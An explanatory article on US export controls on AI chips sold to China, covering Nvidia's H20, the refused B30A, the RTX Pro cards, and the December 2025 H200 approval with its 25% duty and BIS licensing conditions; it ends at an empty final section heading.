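# Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China and the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales

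## US limits on AI chips for China and the H20

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for these chips, responded by designing less powerful versions for China that complied with the limits. The best known is the H20, from Nvidia's Hopper generation. In 2025, Nvidia tried to follow it with chips from the newer Blackwell generation. President Donald Trump's administration refused to allow sales of the strongest of these, the B30A. In December 2025, it instead allowed sales of the H200, a Hopper chip far more powerful than the H20, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

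The kind of control also changed over these years. At first the government published a performance limit, and companies could sell chips below it in China without an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. By the end of 2025, officials were deciding which chips companies could sell, to whom and in what quantity. The change began in April 2025, when the government demanded a licence for the H20 even though Nvidia had built it to fit the published limit.

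### The reasons for the limits

The US government released the first limits on 7 October 2022, and those on AI chips took effect on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and decides licence applications, imposed them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In the rule, BIS argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its citizens.

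Many older controls applied only if the exporter knew that a product would be put to a forbidden use. BIS argued that such uses had become harder to recognise because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. A limit on the chip itself avoids that difficulty because a regulator can check a chip's speed on its datasheet without knowing what the buyer intends to do with it. BIS also wanted to avoid unduly disrupting commercial trade, so it limited only the most advanced chips.

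### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. Traffic between the chip and its working memory did not count towards the 600 gigabytes. BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless they see an exceptional reason to grant it.

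Connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that met both the connection-speed and processing-power thresholds, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept the processing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed its first China chips around the connection-speed threshold. One was the H800, a slightly modified version of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. Chinese firms could buy the H800 for nearly seven months, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

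BIS decided within a year that chips under its line "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped connection speed and relied on two other measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the calculation A × B + C, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Manufacturers must use the rate for dense calculations, not the faster rate that some chips reach by skipping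 zeros. CSET adds that several chips on one circuit board count together, so a seller cannot get under the limit by splitting a processor into smaller chips.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The area includes only processing silicon made with non-planar transistors, typically the 16-nanometre generation or later, and excludes separate memory stacks. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. CSET infers that officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but that this would also have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. Density separates the newer, more efficient designs from the older ones.

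For a data-centre chip bound for China the two measures combine as follows. Where more than one row fits, the strictest applies.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
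| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| Below all these lines | | No licence under this rule |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from these limits if their TPP is below 4,800. If it is 4,800 or higher, they need only the advance notice.

The H20 shows how closely a designer can work to such numbers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. These datasheet figures already include the factor of 2, so the sum is short:

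148 × 16 = 2,368

296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below 2,400. Because it is still above 1,600, the chip must also keep its density under 3.2, which requires more than 740 square millimetres of processing silicon (2,368 ÷ 3.2). A very large chip with much of its computing power disabled meets both conditions, because disabling computing power lowers TPP and density while the area stays the same. The full-strength H100 exceeds the TPP threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

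### Why the H20 stayed strong at inference

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. Calculation speed usually limits training, which builds a model from data, because the chip works through many examples together and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. Memory bandwidth usually limits language model inference, which runs the finished model, because the model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that bandwidth matters especially when the input or output is long.

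The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. A model stored at 16 bits that fills this memory has 48 billion parameters. Generating one token for one user takes about two operations per parameter, or 96 billion in all, but the H20 could perform roughly 3.6 trillion in the 24 milliseconds it spends reading the parameters. About 97% of its processing power goes unused, so the cuts that Nvidia made to satisfy the TPP limit barely slow the model for this user. With many users at once, each parameter read serves all of them, and the chip's weak processing starts to limit its speed.

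Before the H20 reached customers, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new China chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20's peak token output is 20% higher than the H100's, and its wait between tokens is 25% shorter when it handles few requests at once. China could therefore buy a better chip for running language models than the H100, which the United States had banned.

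This was partly deliberate. The 2023 rule set a published threshold below which a seller needs no individual permission, and CSET says such chips "can be exported freely". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the threshold to hold back the training of the most advanced models, from which it expected the greatest military gains, more than the everyday running of models. BIS even invited proposals to exempt powerful chips if their hardware stopped them from working together in large numbers, so that a buyer could train small and medium models but not frontier ones. With a published threshold, a company can check whether a chip will qualify before it commits to a design, and officials need not judge each customer. However, engineers can also aim just below the threshold and improve whatever it leaves out.

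A change in AI undermined the category. *The H20 Problem* argues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 get better answers by using more computation at inference, and that developers now also use inference to generate training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. A chip that is good at inference therefore helps to build frontier models as well as run them. Chinese companies had at first spurned Nvidia's export chips, but heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* describes reports of growing H20 orders in early 2025 for use with DeepSeek's models. Fear of a coming ban may also have increased those orders.

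The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to fix the rules. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a type it already controlled when sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth as a third published threshold, alongside TPP and performance density. Either change would have altered which chips were restricted, but BIS would still have relied on a fixed technical cutoff.

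### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to ship to China the H20 and any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", as Nvidia disclosed to investors. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the filing excerpt in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*. Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also covered AMD's comparable MI308 chip.

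The US now restricted chips by bandwidth, but it did so through a notice sent directly to Nvidia, and it used the H20's own bandwidth as the threshold where earlier rules had given a number. Nvidia could no longer be sure that a slightly slower chip would be allowed, because the phrase "combination thereof" did not specify how officials would weigh memory bandwidth against interconnect bandwidth.

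The supercomputer argument had a basis in existing law, because a separate rule already barred exporters from sending even chips below the TPP limits to China for use in a supercomputer. The Institute for Progress calculated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, and would have had to spread them over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 chips each, to stay under the supercomputer threshold. Few developers would build that way, so the calculation makes a breach likely but does not prove one. The institute's main example is Tencent's training of its Hunyuan-Large model, but the company reports it relies on show only that Tencent may have used H20s. The definition of a supercomputer was also unsettled, and in 2023 BIS had asked the public whether the definition might increasingly cover ordinary commercial data centres.

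The loss was large but bearable for Nvidia. The company had forecast a charge of $5.5 billion, but Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In the same quarter, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s and had total revenue of $44.1 billion. China's share of its revenue had already fallen from 26% in 2022 to 17% in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*.

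### The July reversal and the 15% arrangement

Three months later the administration reversed its decision. AP News' *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD announced in July that Washington would let them resume sales of the H20 and MI308. In early August Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House, and DW reported that the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences that Friday, 8 August.

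It became public over the weekend that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, which a US official confirmed to Reuters (*Nvidia, AMD Forced to Pay US 15% of China AI Chip Sales*, 2025). *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, Bloomberg, 2025) described the payment as part of a deal to secure the licences. On the Monday, Trump said that he had first asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue from AI chip*, 2025).

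The H20 had the same bandwidth in August as in April, and buyers were just as likely to put it in a supercomputer. TechRepublic reported critics' objection that if selling the chip endangers national security, taking a share of the revenue does not remove the danger. The administration could answer that it had reassessed the risk, but then the payment would be unrelated to the purpose of the export control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless presented the arrangement as a possible model for other companies that sell sensitive technology.

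The arrangement was also not yet formal. On Nvidia's earnings call in late August, Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, told analysts that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle. China's cybersecurity regulator was already scrutinising Nvidia at the start of August, as The American Bazaar noted, and during the month the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. The Institute for Progress reports that regulators banned H20 imports within months, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. Those alternatives were weaker, and in spring 2025 the institute estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had around 60% of the H100's inference performance, with enough stockpiled parts for about a million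 units.

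## Nvidia's Blackwell chips for China and the dispute over them

By August 2025 Nvidia was preparing to follow the H20 with two products from its Blackwell generation. It cut down a graphics card, the RTX Pro 6000D, to comply with the US limits. The B30A, a data-centre chip, far exceeded those limits, so Nvidia could sell it in China only if the Trump administration agreed.

### The B30A

Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, the B300, combines two large pieces of processing silicon, called dies, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia had not published the B30A's specifications, so the figures come from press reports or are estimates based on the B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* gives its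 memory as 144 gigabytes and mentions earlier rumours that the same design would be sold worldwide as the B300A.

The B30A's total processing performance (TPP) follows from the B300's. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 13,500 trillion dense operations per second at 4 bits, which already includes the formula's factor of 2:

13,500 × 4 = 54,000 for the B300

54,000 ÷ 2 = 27,000 for the B30A

The B30A's estimated total processing performance is 11 times the H20's 2,368 and more than five times 4,800, the level at which any data-centre chip needs a licence. The Institute for Progress uses a slightly higher estimate of 30,000 and concludes that the B30A would exceed the US threshold "by more than 18 times", because it divides by 1,600, the threshold for chips with a high performance density.

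TPP somewhat overstates the gap between the B30A and the H20. The B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit mode, which Hopper chips such as the H20 lack. At 8 bits the B300 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second, so half a B300 would have a TPP of 18,000, or 7.6 times that of the H20. Developers still did most training at 8 or 16 bits in 2025, so this lower ratio better reflects how much the B30A would have added for training.

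The B30A would have had half the B300's memory bandwidth, or 4 terabytes per second, the same as the H20. It would therefore have run the same model for a single user at about the same speed as the H20. Its advantage was in training and in serving many users at once.

TrendForce, citing Reuters, noted that the B30A would also have kept NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Slower links would not have helped it qualify, because the 2023 thresholds do not depend on connection speed.

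### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia used GDDR7, the ordinary memory of graphics cards, in the RTX Pro 6000D. GDDR7 sits in separate chips around the processor and has far fewer connections to it than high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks right beside the processor and exchanges data over thousands of connections. The RTX Pro 6000D had 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, compared with 96 on the standard RTX Pro 6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*. Removing memory chips also removes their connections, which reduces bandwidth as well as capacity.

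This mattered because the April 2025 licence notice covered any chip that reached the H20's bandwidth. The RTX Pro 5500, a later Nvidia card with the same amount and type of memory, reaches 1.4 terabytes per second, about a third of the H20's figure, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026). Such a card can still run models. In *Nvidia's new B30A chip*, Blackwood describes the RTX Pro 6000D as a product for inference and visualisation and the B30A as one for training.

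Chinese companies showed little interest in the card. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that they hoped Washington would allow something more powerful. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying it. The Institute for Progress suggested that the Chinese government wanted either to promote domestic chips or to gain leverage to obtain the B30A. Either explanation would fit the weak orders, since a company that expects a much better chip within months has little reason to defy a regulator over a weaker one.

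### From Trump's August offer to the November refusal

On 11 August 2025, the day he described bargaining with Huang over the 15% payment, Trump ruled out selling China the full Blackwell chip but said he might accept a weaker version with "30% to 50% off of it". The Institute for Progress calculated that such a chip would have 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power. About a week later, Reuters reported on the B30A, a version with the 50% reduction, and said Nvidia hoped to give Chinese customers samples as early as September.

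In October, however, a White House AI adviser said the administration planned to approve only less advanced chips such as the H20, and only in quantities that preserved the American lead in computing power. The 2023 thresholds do not limit how many permitted chips a company may sell.

Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping on 30 October. Senior advisers reportedly opposed letting Nvidia sell the B30A. On 1 November, the two governments announced a one-year trade truce under which China suspended restrictions on rare earths, among other measures. Trump then told *60 Minutes* that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", referring to the most advanced chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025) treated this as a final decision on Blackwell, although the words "most advanced" could have allowed a halved version such as the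 B30A. In early November, the administration reportedly refused to allow sales of the B30A as well.

The refusal required no new rule because the B30A already exceeded the published limit, and BIS would normally have rejected an export application under the presumption of denial. For three months, however, the outcome had depended on the president's negotiations with Nvidia and China, so neither Nvidia nor its customers could have predicted it from the chip's specifications.

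### Why halving the chip would have done little

Buyers can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Two B30As would contain the same number of dies and memory stacks as one B300. Buyers would mainly lose some communication speed, because two dies inside one package exchange data faster than two separate chips can.

Price determines whether combining weaker chips is a practical substitute for a B300. The Institute for Progress cites reported prices of about $53,000 for a B300, $22,500 for a B30A and $10,000 to $13,000 for an H20. A buyer could match one B300's total processing performance (TPP) with two B30As for $45,000, but would need about 23 H20s, costing at least $230,000. The H20's weak processing made large-scale training expensive. The B30A would have provided computing power in smaller units, at a slightly lower price per unit of performance than the B300.

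A working cluster also needs servers, networks and electricity, and the institute estimated those costs too. It assumed that an eight-chip B30A server would cost 55% as much as a B300 server, by analogy with the prices of H20 and H200 servers. A buyer needs two B30A servers to replace one B300 server, so spending on servers rises to 1.1 times the original. Networking costs double with the number of chips. Energy use falls to 0.8, because the institute assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server. It then weighted these figures by their share of a typical cluster's cost, using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters:

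(0.71 × 1.1) + (0.19 × 2) + (0.10 × 0.8) = 1.24

The Chinese cluster would cost 24% more for the same peak performance, a figure the institute rounded to 20% in its summary. The institute argued that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

The server price is the weakest part of this estimate because Nvidia had not announced one. If a B30A server cost 70% as much as a B300 server, the extra cost would be 45%. The energy assumption matters much less. If each B30A server drew half the power of a B300 server, the result would rise only from 1.24 to 1.26. The institute also assumed that both clusters would achieve the same share of their peak performance, which understates the extra cost of using B30As if the additional communication between chips slows training. Even 45% is small compared with the roughly fourfold price penalty of using H20s.

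### The comparison with Huawei

Supporters of B30A sales argued that Huawei would otherwise take the Chinese market and use the revenue to compete with Nvidia abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated that the B30A would have 2.2 times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C, 25% more memory bandwidth and 2.9 times the performance per dollar of purchase price. The TPP figure again depends on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the B30A would lead by only about a third. The institute expected a wider gap in practice because Huawei's software is less reliable, especially in large clusters.

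Huawei also sells CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its chips and may outperform a single B30A server. The institute considered this comparison misleading because a buyer can network many Nvidia servers together. It also found that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much processing per watt as CloudMatrix.

The difference in production was much larger. The institute converted all chips into B300-equivalents, meaning the number of B300s with the same total TPP. By that measure, American companies would produce 3.67 million in 2025, while five estimates for Huawei ranged from 40,000 to 146,000. High-bandwidth memory was a particular obstacle for Huawei. The institute expected Chinese factories to make only enough of it in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processor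 dies made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened.

The institute argued that if Huawei could not make enough chips for China, B30A sales would take few customers from Huawei and would mostly add to China's total computing power. Chinese officials could also reserve part of the market for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. The institute recommended limiting Huawei directly, through tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

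### The scenarios for the American lead

The institute then estimated how much more computing power the United States would acquire than China in 2026 under nine scenarios. The scenarios differ in how many American chips reach China and in whether chipmakers can expand production to meet the extra demand. If chipmakers cannot, each chip sold to China means one fewer for other customers.

| Chips reaching China | US lead if production expands | US lead if production is fixed |
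|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No exports, 4% of US chips smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned production | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned production | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 45% of all US companies' planned production | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The arithmetic behind the table is simple. The institute assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, that US buyers would get 75% of those not going to China, and that China would make 167,000 of its own. Nvidia's share of the American total is 4.34 million, and 26% of that is 1.13 million. If production expands to cover the Chinese orders, US buyers keep their full 5.17 million and the lead is:

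5.17 ÷ (1.13 + 0.167) = 4.0

If production is fixed, US buyers lose 75% of the 1.13 million chips, and the lead falls to 3.3.

The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the assumption that Chinese companies would stockpile chips, as they did with chipmaking equipment in 2024. For smuggling, the institute started with an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 and assumed that the same share of American production would reach China in 2026.

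The institute's summary contrasts a 31-fold lead without exports with a lead of less than fourfold if the administration approved the B30A. But the first number assumes that the United States stops all smuggling. Compared with the institute's smuggling scenario, B30A sales would reduce the lead from about 12-fold to between three- and fourfold, which is still a large loss for the more modest export scenario. According to *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said that allowing any meaningful quantity would be "functionally ending the export control regime".

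The scenarios count only chips acquired in 2026, not either country's total stock, and they assume that the Chinese government allows companies to buy in bulk. The institute expected China's import restrictions to be short-lived or limited because domestic chips could not meet demand. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Chinese government restricted H200 imports in 2026 even as its companies faced growing demand for computing power. The restrictions support the institute's view that China would protect Huawei whatever the United States sold, but they also make purchases of 26% or 45% of Nvidia's production look too high.

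### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia argued mainly that it was losing the Chinese market. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that Huang has said US restrictions cut the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. A Washington Examiner opinion article by an opponent of the sales lists three arguments that supporters made for selling the H20 and B30A: Nvidia keeps better chips for American customers, Chinese chips have already caught up, and sales keep China dependent on US technology.

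Americans' access to a better chip is little reassurance if Chinese buyers can match it by linking two B30As. Huawei's production figures do not fit the claim that Chinese chips have caught up, even if its best chip comes close to the B30A on some calculations. A more serious argument is that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia, because developers who write their software for its chips find it hard to switch. But Chinese companies already trained most of their models on American chips, and the government was promoting domestic ones to end that dependence. B30A sales might have slowed the shift to domestic chips, but they would have given China much more computing power in the meantime.

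### Blackwell and the RTX Pro 5500 in late 2026

The administration instead approved the older H200 in December 2025, and Chinese buyers still could not buy the B300 in October 2026. In November 2026 Trump spoke of allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, but he later refused them. Such a delay would have been similar to the administration's handling of Hopper chips, which it released to China once Nvidia had a newer generation. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is due to take up much of Nvidia's manufacturing capacity from 2027.

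One Blackwell product was nonetheless on its way to China, the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia introduced in September 2026 as a card for professional workstations. It uses the same die as Nvidia's leading gaming card, the RTX 5090, and has the same 84 gigabytes of memory as the RTX Pro 6000D. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million.

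The companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, Stan reports. A year earlier they had shown little interest in the similar RTX Pro 6000D, but they had since lost hope of getting a more powerful chip and were still short of computing capacity. Nvidia had stopped making the older card, and its price in China had doubled, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти замовили чипів Nvidia на понад $35 млрд* (2026).

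BNN Bloomberg calls the RTX Pro 5500 "export-compliant" and contrasts it with the H200, whose exports officials review individually. As a workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500 qualifies for the 2023 exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which requires at most advance notice to BIS. Its memory bandwidth is also well below the standard in the April 2025 notice. Apparently, then, a company could still sell a Blackwell chip in China by staying within general limits, even while officials decided on H200 sales buyer by buyer.

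This route has the same weakness that the H20 exposed. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card, but the largest buyers are internet companies that want it for running AI models. A single RTX Pro 5500 is a poor substitute for an H20 in that work, because it takes 60 milliseconds to read its full memory once, while the H20 reads a slightly larger memory in 24 milliseconds. However, the published limits do not restrict how many cards a company may buy.

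Production limits how many cards Nvidia can supply. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders, which for the three largest buyers would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. A later report, carried by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at about 1% of all Chinese orders, or some 60,000 cards. Nvidia planned to send samples in December 2026 and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027.

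## How the H200 decision and the licensing rule work

On 8 December 2025, about a month after his administration refused to allow B30A sales, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The US government would receive 25% in exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that Trump did not specify what the 25% was a share of. Trump said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, reported that the Commerce Department was still settling the details for AMD and Intel, and that the approval did not extend to Blackwell or Rubin chips.

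Trump argued that the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Most of these are reasons to sell China almost any chip. The H200's age set it apart, since the administration was still withholding two newer generations.

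### How the H200 compares with the B30A

The H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024, has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory: 141 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. It performs 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives its total processing performance (TPP):

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 4,800 licensing threshold. Its memory bandwidth is only 20% higher, so it improves on the H20 mainly in training and in serving many users at once, as the B30A would have done.

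The administration approved the H200 just after refusing the B30A. The H200 is a generation older, but it is nearly as powerful for training at 8 or 16 bits. The B30A's estimated TPP of 27,000 is 1.7 times the H200's, but that figure relies on its 4-bit mode. At 8 bits, the B30A's TPP would be 18,000, which is 14% higher than the H200's. The H200 also has more memory bandwidth than the B30A and almost the same memory capacity.

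### The performance limits of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, an application to sell the H200 in China faced a presumption of denial. BIS now reviews such applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter provides nine certifications.

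Total memory bandwidth includes traffic to memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot reduce the figure by moving memory out of the package. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed a bandwidth threshold to restrict chips like the H20. BIS instead used bandwidth to set an upper limit on the chips it would consider allowing. Exporters must also report connection speed and memory capacity, but BIS sets no limit on either.

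| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B30A (estimated) | 27,000 | 4,000 | No, TPP too high |

AMD's MI325X performs 1,307.4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which puts it less than half a percent under the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify, and it probably chose the limit to include them. Nvidia, by contrast, had designed the H20 to fit a limit the government had already set.

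Nvidia could bring the B30A below 21,000 by disabling part of its 4-bit mode, but BIS added a sales condition that prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip for China in this way.

### The limit tied to US sales

Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the model first went on sale. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, which for a single model is the same as counting chips. For example, if US customers had received one million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its allowance is zero. According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

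The H20 is far below both performance limits, but Nvidia made it for China, so it would have little or no allowance under this condition. It needs a licence only because of the April 2025 notice to Nvidia, and officials can apparently keep handling it separately.

The allowance depends on all US sales since launch, so it tends to be larger for chips that have sold for years. Each model has its own allowance, so Chinese companies could buy MI325Xs in addition to H200s. BIS does not cap the total computing power that China may acquire.

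Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for their advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. The sales also must not divert factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, points out that Nvidia's supplier TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with the same manufacturing processes. When those production lines are full, almost any additional H200 could displace a Blackwell chip. BIS asks for supporting data but does not explain how to determine what a factory would otherwise have made.

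### Buyer screening and testing

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no such user will have remote access to them. It must give BIS the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and a description of the site's physical security. It must also list any cloud customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are there.

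A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's agreement to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to any user not disclosed in the licence application. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. Read literally, the rule would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from doing so with a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

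Much of this information must come from the Chinese buyer, but the exporter is responsible for certifying it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns clients of the resulting "certification risk". BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but none of the nine requires the exporter to confirm after delivery that the approved buyer still has the chips.

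An independent laboratory must also test each shipment in the United States before export, although it may test only a sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. It checks the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity against the licence application. Testing could expose a modified or mislabelled chip, but it adds little information about a product as well known as the H200 and none about the buyer.

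Testing also brings the chips into the United States, where customs can charge a duty on them. The think tank CNAS (2026) suggests the testing requirement may therefore be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. heise online's *AI Chips for China* describes a Wall Street Journal report that makes a similar point.

### Shipments that remain under presumption of denial

BIS still applies the presumption of denial to:

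- chips at or above either performance limit, including the B30A
- applications without the required certifications
- shipments to China from outside the United States, including directly from Taiwan
- transfers from one company to another within China
- shipments to other countries under a US arms embargo
- shipments to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or an embargoed country

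For example, chips for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would not qualify for case-by-case review. An H200 that an approved buyer wanted to resell to another Chinese company would not qualify either.

### How the government collects the 25%

Trump imposed the 25% duty by proclamation on 14 January 2026, and it took effect the next day alongside the BIS rule. For an H200 bound for China, the process works as follows:

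1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and an importer brings it into the United States.
2. US customs charges a duty of 25% of the chip's import value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, and the exporter sends the results to BIS.
4. The exporter ships the chip to the licensed buyer in China, and the government keeps the duty.

The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for US data centres, research, startups, repairs, public bodies, and consumer and industrial products from the duty. The Commerce Secretary can exempt further uses. The duty therefore applies almost entirely to chips that pass through the US on their way abroad. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but Trump excluded such refunds here. The law firm Covington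 (2026) notes that the duty and the BIS rule use similar but not identical performance criteria.

BIS also requires the testing to take place in US "customs territory". Companies can hold imported goods in foreign trade zones without paying duty, but US law treats these zones as outside that territory, so an exporter apparently cannot avoid the duty by having the chips tested in one.

The 25% duty applies to the chip's value at import, so the government may not receive 25% of Nvidia's sales revenue. If an importer declared a value of $20,000 for a chip that later sold in China for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price.

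### Whether the payment is legal

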